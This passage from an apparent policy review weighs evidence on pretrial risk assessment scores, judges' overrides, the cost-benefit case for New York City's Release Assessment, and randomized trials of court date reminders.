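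Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same state to separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. From June 2011, low- and moderate-risk cases came with a recommendation for lenient bail, and high-risk cases did not. Defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff had almost the same score, so a jump in leniency at the cutoff must come mainly from the recommendation. Albright also compared how decisions in each group changed after June 2011. For cases near the cutoff, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40 percent.

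Albright's interpretation is that judges who follow an official recommendation are blamed less if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. If so, the score affects decisions partly by changing how much blame a judge faces for a mistake, which has little to do with how well the score predicts.

In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, the policy took effect overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared people who entered the system just before the change with those who entered just after, since the two groups should be alike in everything except the score. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither change lasted more than two months. In an earlier version of the study, low-income defendants accounted for most of the effect.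 Violent crime before trial didn't increase, though there was some sign that nonviolent crime did.

A fading effect can greatly raise the cost of preventing each missed court date. In the previous section's invented county, the tool cost $400,000 a year and prevented 100 missed court dates, or $4,000 each. If it had worked at that rate for only the first two months of the year, it would have prevented about 17, at $24,000 each.

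The largest evaluations are the hardest to interpret because the courts changed so much else at the same time. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), from the nonprofit research organization MDRC, covered more than 60,000 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in June 2014. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA, reports in its summary, *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*, that courts used money bail less and released more people without it, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime.

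Those are good results for the county, but the study measured the combined effect of the PSA and the policies that came with it. Mecklenburg had trained magistrates, judges and court staff in the standards for release and detention before it introduced the tool. It was also already using another risk assessment, as MDRC notes in a supplement, so the study compares the new tool and policies with older ones. It can't show whether the PSA improved on judges working without a score, or whether the training would have been enough on its own.

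In 2017 New Jersey nearly abolished money bail, set deadlines for bringing cases to trial, and introduced the PSA statewide, all as part of the same reform. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that police there also see the score before the judge does, when they decide how to proceed after an arrest. A drop in the jail population could come from any of these changes, so a county that buys only the software shouldn't expect the same results.

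Matching is another way to build a comparison group. *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes* (Lowder and colleagues, 2021) matched 2,631 Indiana defendants assessed during a one-year pilot with two groups of similar defendants who had no assessment. This kind of matching can even out age, charges and criminal record, but not differences missing from the records, such as why one person got an assessment and another didn't.

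The wider literature has the same weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, who pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice. The odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower where officials used a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15 percent lower. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. The randomized trials have not found reductions close to that size.

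### When judges override the score

When given the PSA, judges in Dane County went against its recommendation in roughly 30 percent of cases. An override can account for something the score leaves out, such as a defendant's mental illness, or it can reintroduce the errors the court adopted the score to reduce.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked out which of these was happening in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk assessment for many years. A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so comparing judges directly would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released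 the 70 percent with the lowest scores.

This requires an estimate for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The city assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. More lenient judges released defendants of a kind that stricter judges held, and the researchers used this pattern to project what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released. The result depends on that projection, though it held up under several ways of making it.

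On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding it at random.

The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and they seem to have used information that it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much more likely to order treatment or counseling, and less likely to set money bail. The weaker judges overweighted facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to recent cases, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had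 been arrested for a serious violent offense.

A county would have trouble using this finding to decide which judges should be free to override the score. The two groups had similar politics, demographics and years of experience. The only clear difference in background was that the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The top 10 percent were also only about six of the 62 judges in the sample. A court could instead track its own judges' overrides and show each judge the results, though it would need years of cases and someone to analyze them.

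These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where commissioners did better than the score alone, but the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis tested the county's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. An algorithm can rank people better than most judges and still give worse advice if its threshold is wrong. The tools, courts and judges also differed.

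Simulations in which the algorithm makes the decision predict larger gains than any field study has found, but a judge who gets a score as advice can ignore it.

### Does poor implementation explain the weak results?

Supporters of risk scores can reasonably say that these studies tested courts that barely used them. In New York City, judges don't follow the assessment's recommendations and are inconsistent across racial groups, according to *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025), a news digest from the Pretrial Justice Institute. The Texas and Kentucky effects wore off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia also relied on risk scores less over time when sentencing people for felonies. They gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust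 evidence that reoffending fell.

On this view, better training and closer monitoring would produce better outcomes. Raji and Liu's simulations of the Dane County trial somewhat support the argument, but they measure the effect on judges' decisions, not on missed court dates or arrests.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) uses a natural experiment to study what happens when judges comply more. Just before competitive partisan elections, judges facing a vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, which is some evidence against the implementation argument. However, election pressure is an unusual reason to comply, and it affected only one kind of recommendation, so a well-run training program might do better.

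Training may not produce much compliance either. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. A judge who cites the score only when it supports a decision may already understand it well, in which case compliance would depend on changing the judge's reasons for using it.

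The 5 percent estimate from Dane County is the more serious problem for the argument. If it holds elsewhere, a court could persuade every judge to follow the score and still prevent few missed court dates, because the two kinds of bail they choose between have nearly the same effect on most defendants. The estimate comes from one county, and the Access to Justice Lab has said it will check whether it holds in its other trials. It also compares only signature bonds with cash bail. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city often ordered treatment or counseling, and the evidence on bail doesn't show whether those work.

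Poor implementation probably explains some of the weak effect on judges' decisions and much less of the lack of effect on defendants. A county has to use the score with the judges it has, so if that takes a year of training and regular audits of overrides to have an effect, the county should include those costs when comparing the score with what else it could buy.

Counties continue to commission accuracy studies, but these studies can't show what happens when judges are given a risk score. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), for example, checked the PSA's scores against 4,570 cases in South Dakota. Such a study can show whether a score ranks local defendants acceptably and whether it does so equally well across races, but the PSA can pass that test in a county where it changes no outcomes.

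Leniency is the better-supported benefit of a risk score. In Utah and Travis County, judges with a score required money from fewer people, and the evidence shows no large increase in crime, though it can't rule out a small one. This helps the people released and may save the jail money. But Albright's findings suggest that much of this leniency can come from the recommendation, which a county writes for itself. A county that mainly wants fewer people held on cash bail should also consider a written presumption of release for most low-level charges, which its judges could apply without a score.

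## Does the low price of an algorithm settle the question?

A score that changes judges' decisions only slightly can still be worth its price, because software costs much less than jail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) argues this forcefully. It estimates that the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is infinite for algorithms used in pretrial release, heart attack testing, workplace safety inspections and college course placement, meaning that each would save the government more than it cost.

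### Why software might beat most programs

Many public decisions involve ranking people and acting on those at the top of the list. If officials have ranked them badly, an agency can gain a lot just by reordering the list. Economists usually assume that an agency has already dealt with its most worthwhile cases, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. But in the New York City records that Ludwig and colleagues cite, judges jailed about 10 percent of a large group of defendants who posed almost no risk. They released nearly half of a group whose risk of missing court or committing a new crime was as high as four in five.

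A judge may jail a low-risk defendant without misjudging the risk, because the judge may know something that the records leave out or care about more than court attendance. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between late 2008 and late 2013. They tested whether any private information, together with any way of weighing jail against missed court dates, could explain each judge's decisions. The weights could vary with a few facts, such as the defendant's race and age. For at least 20 percent of the judges, no such combination could explain the decisions, and the usual mistake was to treat high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. This is good evidence that about five judges misranked defendants, but it leaves open how many of the other 20 did the same.

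The other argument is that software is easier to scale. A program that works in a pilot with devoted staff often weakens when an ordinary agency runs it across a whole city, whereas software makes the same calculation for every defendant at little extra cost.

An algorithm's low price does not settle the question, because the effect of a pretrial assessment also depends on whether judges follow it. All five New York City boroughs use the same score, so comparing them is a fair check. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied people charged with nonviolent felonies whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision. Judges granted it to 72 percent of them in the Bronx, 58 percent in Brooklyn and about 40 percent in the other three boroughs. In Queens the share fell from 50 to 40 percent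 between 2021 and 2023. Differences between boroughs remained after the researchers adjusted for charges and criminal history, though prosecutors' policies may account for some of them.

### The New York calculation

New York City asked a University of Chicago research center that Ludwig runs to help replace the score its judges had used since 2003. The new one, called the Release Assessment, starts everyone at 25 points and subtracts some for eight facts, such as past warrants. Ludwig and colleagues had no evaluation of its effects to draw on, so they combined an earlier simulation with figures on cost:

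| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People detained each year | 20,000 bail-eligible arraignments × 50% | 10,000 |
| Fewer detentions if the algorithm decided | 40% of 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Fewer detentions if judges only see the score | one quarter of 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Government saving per jail stay | 115 days × $1,500 × 20% | $34,500 |
| Government saving per year | 1,000 × $34,500 | $34.5 million |
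| Benefit to defendants | 1,000 × $3,200 | $3.2 million |
| Cost of the tool | reported $2.7 million, raised by about half | $4 million |

The 40 percent comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who simulated the city's past release decisions as if a machine-learning model had made them. Using the model could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 40 percent with no increase in missed court dates or crime. The city's point score is a much simpler tool, and judges can ignore it, so Ludwig and colleagues count only a quarter of that gain.

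The starting figure of 10,000 is fairly accurate. The Center for Court Innovation (2021) reported that the city's judges set bail or ordered remand (jail with no option to pay) an average of 650 times a month in the first half of 2020 and 1,015 times a month in the second, or about 10,000 times over the year. Some people paid bail at once and never went to jail, so the number of jail stays is somewhat lower.

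Ramey reported in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* that the tool took five years and $2.7 million to develop. Ludwig and colleagues raise this to $4 million to cover public employees' time, and assume that the city has to rebuild the tool every year. Under these assumptions, the government comes out $30.5 million ahead, so the MVPF is infinite. The net benefit is $33.7 million, so the result is favorable on either measure.

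The infinite marginal value of public funds (MVPF) depends on the rest of the public losing nothing. Ludwig and colleagues assume this because the simulation held missed court dates and crime constant. But judges could respond to the score by releasing more people without choosing them any better, and some of those people would miss court or commit crimes. If that harm came to more than $3,200 per person released, the public and the defendants together would be worse off, and the MVPF would no longer be infinite. The policy would then trade some public harm for jail savings. That might still be a good trade, since the net benefit stays positive until the harm reaches $33,700 per person, but a written presumption of release could make the same trade without an algorithm.

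### How many jail stays would cover the cost?

Dividing $4 million by $34,500 gives a break-even point of 116 averted jail stays a year. That is about 1 percent of the 10,000 detentions and less than 3 percent of the gain in the simulation. The table applies effects of different sizes to New York's figures.

| Effect on detention | Stays averted in a year | Government's gain or loss | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
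| 10%, as the paper assumes | 1,000 | $30.5 million gain | Infinite |
| 8.5% for two months, as in Travis County | 142 | $0.9 million gain | Infinite |
| 1% | 100 | $0.55 million loss | 0.58 |
| None | 0 | $4 million loss | 0 |

Even the short-lived effect that Sloan and colleagues found in Texas would just about cover the tool's cost. The Utah trial is more encouraging. Its 5.3-point rise in release without cash bail would mean about 1,060 more such releases in New York, though many of those people would otherwise have paid bail. According to the Center for Court Innovation, 45 percent of New York felony defendants with bail set in 2020 paid within 30 days. At that rate, the tool would avert about 580 longer stays, five times the break-even number.

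Dane County's trial found no significant change in days in jail, but that doesn't show that its tool belongs in the bottom row. The break-even effect is only 0.6 percentage points of all bail-eligible arraignments. In a trial of 5,000 cases where judges detain half the defendants, the 95 percent interval would extend about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish a tool that wastes the whole $4 million from one that pays for itself.

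The MVPF also changes abruptly near the break-even point. It is below 1 at 106 stays and infinite at 116, so a difference of ten stays out of 10,000 can change the result from a poor use of money to an apparently perfect one.

The saving per stay is less certain than the cost of the tool. Ludwig and colleagues count only 20 percent of the average daily cost of jail, partly because staffing at Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, hardly changed as its population fell. Vera's figures for Washington State give about 12 percent in the short run and 74 percent in the long run. The saving also depends on the length of the stay. Judges who become more lenient probably start with the defendants who worry them least, and those people would often have left jail sooner than average. According to the news report that gave the 115-day figure, that is four times the national average, so the last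 column below uses 29 days.

| Share of average jail cost saved | Break-even with 115-day stays | Break-even with 29-day stays |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 194 | 767 |
| 20% | 116 | 460 |
| 74% | 32 | 125 |

The higher rates of saving are also harder to reach when the effect is small. Averting 1,000 stays of 115 days lowers the average daily jail population by about 315 people, enough to close three of the 100-bed units that Vera uses in its staffing estimates. Averting 116 such stays lowers it by only 37, so the jail would probably have to keep all its officers.

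Rebuilding the tool every year is a very pessimistic assumption, though. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) still describes a tool with eight factors, drawn from 1.6 million of the city's cases. Goh and colleagues report that, in a later check, it predicted attendance better in 2022 and 2023 than in the 2014 cases used for its first validation. If one build lasts six years, the tool has to avert only about 20 stays a year to pay for itself, but its effect has to last too. A tool that averted 142 stays in its first two months and none afterwards would cover the cost of one build but not a second.

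### Counties with cheaper jails

Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that spending $4 million to build a tool makes less sense for a small place such as Scarsdale, a suburb of New York, unless many suburbs can share it. The case is also weaker where jail costs less. If stays last 29 days and each day averted saves about $59, the long-run figure for Washington, an averted stay saves about $1,700. A county that built its own tool every year would have to avert about 2,350 stays a year to break even. Vera's $59 figure dates from 2009, but even at twice that saving the county would have to avert nearly 1,200, more than Ludwig and colleagues expect for New York City.

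The PSA partly solves this problem because it is free, but Montana still budgets about $250,000 a year for pretrial software and staff. A county would have to avert 147 stays at $1,700 each to cover that amount. If it averted one stay for every 20 hearings, as in the New York calculation, it would need about 2,900 hearings a year. Many rural counties have far fewer, so they would have to share staff with other counties.

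New York's $4 million price also depended on an interview system the city already had. Since the 1970s, a nonprofit called the Criminal Justice Agency has interviewed defendants before their first hearing, and the score uses the phone numbers and housing histories it collects. A county without such a system would have to hire interviewers to adopt a similar tool.

### What happened after New York adopted the tool

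Ludwig and colleagues defend their estimate of 1,000 averted stays by comparing the old and new recommendations. On recent cases, the 2003 score recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants. The new score recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 percent. Since release recommendations rose by 40 or 50 percentage points, they consider a 5-point rise in actual releases a cautious guess.

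The published data show little sign of such a rise. People charged with violent felonies matter most here, since state law still allows bail in nearly all their cases. The Center for Court Innovation found that judges released 33 percent of them on recognizance in 2016, 34 percent in 2019 and 27 percent in the last quarter of 2020. Judges also followed the tool less over time. When it recommended release in a violent felony case, they agreed 44 percent of the time in its first months (Peterson 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*) and 30 percent of the time from 2021 to 2023 (Goh and colleagues). In 41 percent of those later cases, they set bail or ordered remand. Most of the rest got supervised release, so the tool may have kept some people out of jail in ways these figures don't measure.

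Poor prediction doesn't seem to be the problem. The tool's revalidation, *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), found an AUC of 0.796, well above the usual range for pretrial tools. Of the people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90 percent attended every court date.

Judges may have been worried about something other than missed court dates. New York law requires them to base bail on whether the defendant will return to court, and the tool predicts only that. Yet judges followed its release recommendations in 48 percent of violent assault cases and only 11 percent of violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons. A high attendance score, however accurate, doesn't reassure a judge who fears a shooting, and the training that Goh and colleagues recommend probably wouldn't change that.

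They also found that judges in violent felony cases followed release recommendations for 26 percent of Black defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. Adjusting for other factors reduced the gap to 9 percentage points. This finding weakens Ludwig and colleagues' suggestion that Black and Hispanic defendants, who make up most of the jail population, would benefit disproportionately.

None of these figures isolates the tool's effect. Goh and colleagues couldn't tell whether judges looked at the score. It evidently matters in some cases. Ramey describes a Brooklyn hearing where a prosecutor asked for $15,000 bail, the defense lawyer pointed to a score of 25 out of 25, and the judge released the defendant without bail. The timing also ruled out a simple before-and-after comparison of the city. The tool reached Manhattan on November 12, 2019, and Staten Island three weeks later. A state law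 ended bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies on January 1, 2020, and the pandemic suspended the assessments in March.

In early 2024 Ludwig and colleagues wrote that a formal evaluation was still in progress. Neither an evaluation nor a direct reply to their paper seems to have appeared since. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment Validation Plan* describes courtroom observers who recorded whether judges and lawyers mentioned the old assessment in thousands of cases in 2018 and additional cases in 2019. Repeating those observations with the new tool would help show whether anyone uses it, but not how many jail stays it prevents.

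### The other three algorithms

The estimates for workplace safety and medicine also rest on simulations. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that using an algorithm to pick which workplaces federal inspectors visit would prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries and save workers $844 million in lost earnings, on which the government would collect about $209 million in tax.

If an algorithm ranked emergency patients with chest pain by their risk of a heart attack, doctors could order 34.7 percent fewer tests, saving Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, about $4.8 billion a year. But some of that saving comes from a stricter rule about how much benefit justifies a test, and Medicare could adopt that rule without an algorithm.

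The college placement algorithm has much firmer support, because Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2023) measured its benefits in a randomized trial at seven colleges. They compared it with the usual test scores for deciding which students should start in remedial courses, which cover material below college level. The algorithm raised placement into college-level courses by 2.6 percentage points in math and 13.6 points in English, and pass rates did not fall. Students took 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned 0.53 more college credits on average. They saved about $150 each and the government saved $230, against a cost of $140.

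So the government gains $90 per student, far less than in the New York calculation. If its savings had been 40 percent lower, the MVPF would have been finite. But these effects were measured in real colleges. The algorithm also replaced one placement rule with another, so the result probably depended much less on whether an official chose to take its advice.

Ludwig and colleagues call for more research and careful evaluation, not for governments to roll out every algorithm with a high MVPF, and they warn that badly designed algorithms can do serious harm. They also consider it premature to say that algorithms beat traditional policies on average. Of the 130 policies in the MVPF library they consulted, 19 already had an infinite MVPF. The choice of comparison matters too, because most of their examples replace unaided human judgment, which they call a low bar. They cite an algorithm for predicting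 police misconduct that did only modestly better than a simple count of each officer's past incidents.

The low price does make a gamble reasonable. If New York had given the estimate of 1,000 averted stays a 12 percent chance of being right and expected no effect otherwise, it would still have recovered its $4 million on average. The same reasoning applies to any other $4 million proposal that might empty jail beds, so the city would need to know the odds for each.

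For this tool, a trial could have improved those odds quickly. If judges detain half of defendants and see scores only in randomly chosen cases, about 3,100 cases give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point fall in the detention rate. New York has that many bail-eligible arraignments in about two months. Detecting an effect just large enough to break even would take about 230,000 cases, or more than eleven years.

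## How well do court reminders work?

A court reminder goes straight to the defendant, so it doesn't have to change a judge's decision to work. Its effect depends on how many people would otherwise miss court for reasons a message can fix.

### Why people miss court

The Crime and Justice Institute surveyed people jailed for missing court in Kentucky and Utah. Overall, the most common reasons they gave were forgetting the date and not knowing about it, followed by lack of transportation and then not understanding the pretrial process. Few said they had stayed away on purpose, though anyone in jail has a reason not to admit it. People facing serious charges were more likely to say they had.

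Currin (2026), in *Failure to Appear in Court*, a review for Dane County, reports that 79 percent of the 432 people surveyed gave more than one reason. The shares in the first section come from the remaining fifth, or about 90 people, so they are rough. The overlap also limits what a reminder can do, because someone who knows the right day may still lack transportation or care for dependents. About half of all respondents agreed at least somewhat that it was hard to find transportation to court, and about two-thirds of those with dependents said the same about finding care.

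Some people miss court even though they know the date. Currin also describes interviews with 50 people who had missed court in Lake County, Illinois. One was a homeless man whose shelter dropped residents at a library and wouldn't guarantee a bed that night to anyone who left before 2:30. He emailed the pretrial office and mistakenly thought that had rescheduled his hearing. Among those interviewed, 28 percent said going to court that day would have put their income, food or shelter at risk.

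*Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports a national poll of 2,016 adults that covered civil, family and traffic cases as well as criminal ones. Among people who said they or someone in their household had missed a court date, 37 percent gave forgetting as the main reason, 8 percent not receiving notice and 5 percent confusing information. Another 18 percent cited work or other obligations, 8 percent lack of a ride and 8 percent fear of going to jail.

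A message could address about half of the reasons given in the poll and about half of the single-reason answers in the jail survey. Reminders would probably prevent a smaller share of missed court dates, because they work only if the message arrives and the person has no other obstacle.

Court paperwork can itself cause confusion. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, studied the summons that New York City police hand out for minor offenses such as drinking in public. The old form put the court date at the bottom, below details like the person's height and hair color, and mentioned the arrest warrant for missing court only on the back. The city moved both the date and the warning to near the top of the front. The researchers compared the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first to get a new one. Missed court dates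 fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 percent. In a separate online experiment, 38 percent of people who saw the new form could recall the court date, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the old one.

### The Santa Clara trial

The Santa Clara trial by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in October 2025, is the most informative on how reminders affect jailing. It covered public defender clients who faced felonies, misdemeanors or supervision violations and had court dates between May 2022 and August 2023. All had a cellphone number on file and had never received an automated reminder from the office. The trial randomly assigned 2,898 clients to receive texts and 2,811 to receive none.

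The texts went out seven days, three days and one day before each court date. They gave the time and courtroom, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese, and asked the client to reply "yes" to confirm. Clients who hadn't confirmed by the last day got a firmer message, which warned that the judge might issue a warrant and gave their lawyer's phone number.

| Outcome | No texts | Texts | Reduction (95% interval) |
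|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.1) |
| Any missed-court warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% | 3.1 points (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jailed on such a warrant, with no new charge | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 points (0.2 to 2.6) |

In the last two rows, the fall in jailing is a little under half the fall in warrants, and about half of the office's clients with warrants from earlier years went to jail within two years. These similar proportions make the jail result easier to believe than its wide interval alone would suggest. The effects were similar for felony and misdemeanor cases.

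The longer-term estimates are probably somewhat low, because after the first phase of the trial the office began texting everyone from that phase, including the people who had been getting no texts. The researchers also counted every client in their randomly assigned group, including the 85 in the texting group who got no reminder for their first date and the 107 who opted out, more than half of them because the number was wrong. This keeps the two groups comparable and shows what the program achieves with its ordinary failures included.

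About half of the texted clients confirmed that they would attend. Of these, 2.9 percent got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8 percent of those who didn't confirm. The gap doesn't show that replying helps, since people who answer official texts are probably more likely to turn up anyway.

The messages cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, or roughly $19 for each defendant spared a warrant. These figures cover adding one more person to a working system, not building the system.

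### Other trials

Seven earlier randomized trials give a wider range of results. Fishbane and colleagues tested text messages in New York City after the new summons form came into use there. Emanuel and Ho tested texts in a large county court system (*Tripping through hoops*, 2024). Bornstein, Tomkins and colleagues tested postcards in Nebraska (*Reducing Courts’ Failure-to-Appear Rate by Written Reminders*, 2013), and Russell Ferri tested live phone calls in New York State. The other three trials, by Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Dierks (2018), Chivers and Barnes (2018), and Owens and Sloan (2023) in Shasta County, California, found no statistically significant effect.

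| Trial | People | Missed court without reminders | Change with reminders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, three texts | 23,243 with summonses for minor offenses | 37.9% | −8.0 points | Yes |
| Large county court, three texts | 30,870 due at a first hearing | 21% | −8.2 points | Yes |
| Nebraska, one postcard | Misdemeanor defendants in 14 counties | 12.6% | −2.9 points | Yes |
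| New York State, live calls | Defendants released before a first hearing | About 19% | −7 points | Yes |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues, one text or call | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points | No (P = 0.07) |
| Shasta County, texts | 1,096 with housing | 50% | −6 points | No (P = 0.08) |
| Chivers and Barnes, one text | 946 | 22.5% (warrants) | +1.8 points | No (P = 0.51) |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if reminders had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05.

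Counting significant results makes this record look more mixed than it is. J-PAL's *Using simple reminders to reduce failures to appear in court*, a 2023 review from a research network that specializes in randomized trials, covers 12 trials and reports that nine found reductions and three found no effect. But two of those three measured fewer missed court dates, with P values not far above the cutoff for significance. The third, by Chivers and Barnes, had only 946 people. If they were split evenly, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.6 percentage points fewer warrants to 7.2 points more. Santa Clara's 2.5-point fall lies inside that range, so the two results don't conflict.

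Part of the remaining variation comes from how many people miss court without reminders. New York City had three times Santa Clara's rate of missed dates and about three times its reduction in percentage points, so the relative reductions were nearly the same, at 21 percent in New York City and 20 percent in Santa Clara. A county can therefore better guess the effect of reminders by applying a relative reduction to its own rate than by copying another place's percentage points. It would still be a guess, since the large county court's relative reduction was 39 percent.

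The kind of case probably matters too. New York's summonses called people to court 60 to 90 days after a minor ticket, so the dates were easy to forget. In the New York State trial, calls helped more when people waited longer between arrest and first hearing. Santa Clara's clients had a lawyer who might already have reminded them, so the texts may have added less.

Wording seems to make some difference. In New York City, texts that warned of a warrant for missing court cut missed dates by 8.9 percentage points, while texts that only helped people plan the trip cut them by 6.0. Nebraska's postcards worked best when they named the penalties, which lowered the rate of missed dates from 12.6 to 8.3 percent. The Santa Clara researchers found no significant difference between two wordings and have since begun another trial on wording. No randomized trial of reminders seems to have appeared in 2026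 so far.

Zottola, Crozier and colleagues (2023) pooled 12 studies of postcard, call and text reminders, covering 79,255 people, in *Court date reminders reduce court nonappearance*. Reminders significantly reduced the odds of missing court, though the researchers call the reduction modest. The effect was slightly larger in studies without felony cases. The researchers found no systematic difference between formats, or between one reminder and several.

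The low quality of those studies is a reason to expect a smaller effect than their average. The researchers rated nine of the 12 as low quality and three as moderate, and only seven controlled who received reminders. The more rigorous studies generally found smaller effects. The median of the study results Currin lists is a relative reduction of about 27 percent, somewhat larger than the reductions in Santa Clara and New York City.

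Summaries of this research can overstate the largest effects. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) gives relative reductions in missed court dates of 11 to 61 percent. The 61 percent figure comes from a study of phone calls in which, according to Currin's list, missed dates fell from 51.8 to 35.5 percent, a relative reduction of 31 percent. Pew's later overview gives a range of 12 to 53 percent.

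A county could fairly safely plan on reminders reducing missed court dates by 20 percent. By comparison, the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) found no significant change in missed court dates.

### Warrants, jail and rearrest

Most of these trials measured only whether people came to their next hearing. A missed date doesn't always lead to a warrant, because the judge can excuse it. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports a Seattle trial of free transit in which 42 percent of people who got no transit card missed their first pretrial hearing, but only 26 percent got a warrant for it. Preventing 100 missed dates there might prevent about 60 warrants, or fewer if judges tend to excuse the kind of absence that reminders prevent.

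New York City's summons courts open a warrant whenever someone misses the date, so missed dates and warrants are nearly the same outcome there. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the new form and the texts together led to 30,000 fewer warrants over three years. But a person who comes in late can often get the warrant canceled, and many of these warrants might never have led to an arrest.

There is less evidence that reminders keep people out of jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a significant reduction in jailing on warrants for missed court dates. Emanuel and Ho studied five times as many people and found a much larger fall in missed dates, but no significant effect on jail bookings. They point out that a warrant may do little harm to someone who avoids the police. The defendants in their study faced less serious charges on average, which may also matter, since judges have less reason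 to hold someone over a minor case.

A county mainly wants to know whether reminders reduce the number of people jailed for any reason. In Santa Clara, 24 percent of clients who got no texts were jailed at some point during the trial, compared with 22 percent of those who got them. The researchers report these rounded figures without testing the difference, and my rough interval for it is about zero to four percentage points. The result is consistent with the fall in warrant jailings and gives no sign that clients who avoided jail on a warrant were jailed on other charges instead.

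Reminders save few jail days. Texting 1,000 clients would keep about 14 out of jail, and the office's spot check suggests that most people jailed on these warrants stay at least several days. At ten days each, that would save 140 days, less than half a year's use of one jail bed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues expect little effect on the overall jail population. The benefit goes mainly to the 14 people, who avoid the risk of losing a job or home.

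None of these trials shows a fall in arrests for new offenses, and any fall would probably be too small for a trial to detect. If each avoided jail stay cut a person's chance of a later arrest by 10 percentage points, 1,000 reminders would prevent one or two arrests.

### What limits reminders at scale

A trial that enrolls only people with phone numbers overstates how much text reminders would reduce missed dates among everyone due in court. Of the 21,343 Santa Clara clients with an eligible court date during the trial, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a cellphone number for 14,063, or 66 percent. In New York City, only 11 percent of people given a summons gave the officer a number. An 8-point reduction among that 11 percent is less than 1 point across everyone with a summons. The redesigned form reached all of them and cut missed dates by 6.2 points.

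People whom courts can't reach also tend to miss court more often. New Yorkers who gave no phone number missed 40.8 percent of their dates, compared with 37.9 percent for those who gave one and got no texts. In Shasta County, 55 percent of texts to people with housing went through, but only 35 percent of texts to people without housing did, and the trial found no effect on people without housing. Homelessness brings other obstacles, so better phone records might not be enough. Courts can mail reminders to people who have an address but no phone number. Sacramento County mailed reminders for misdemeanor hearings while it explored a text system, according to ideas42's *Stamping Out Missed Court Dates* (2024).

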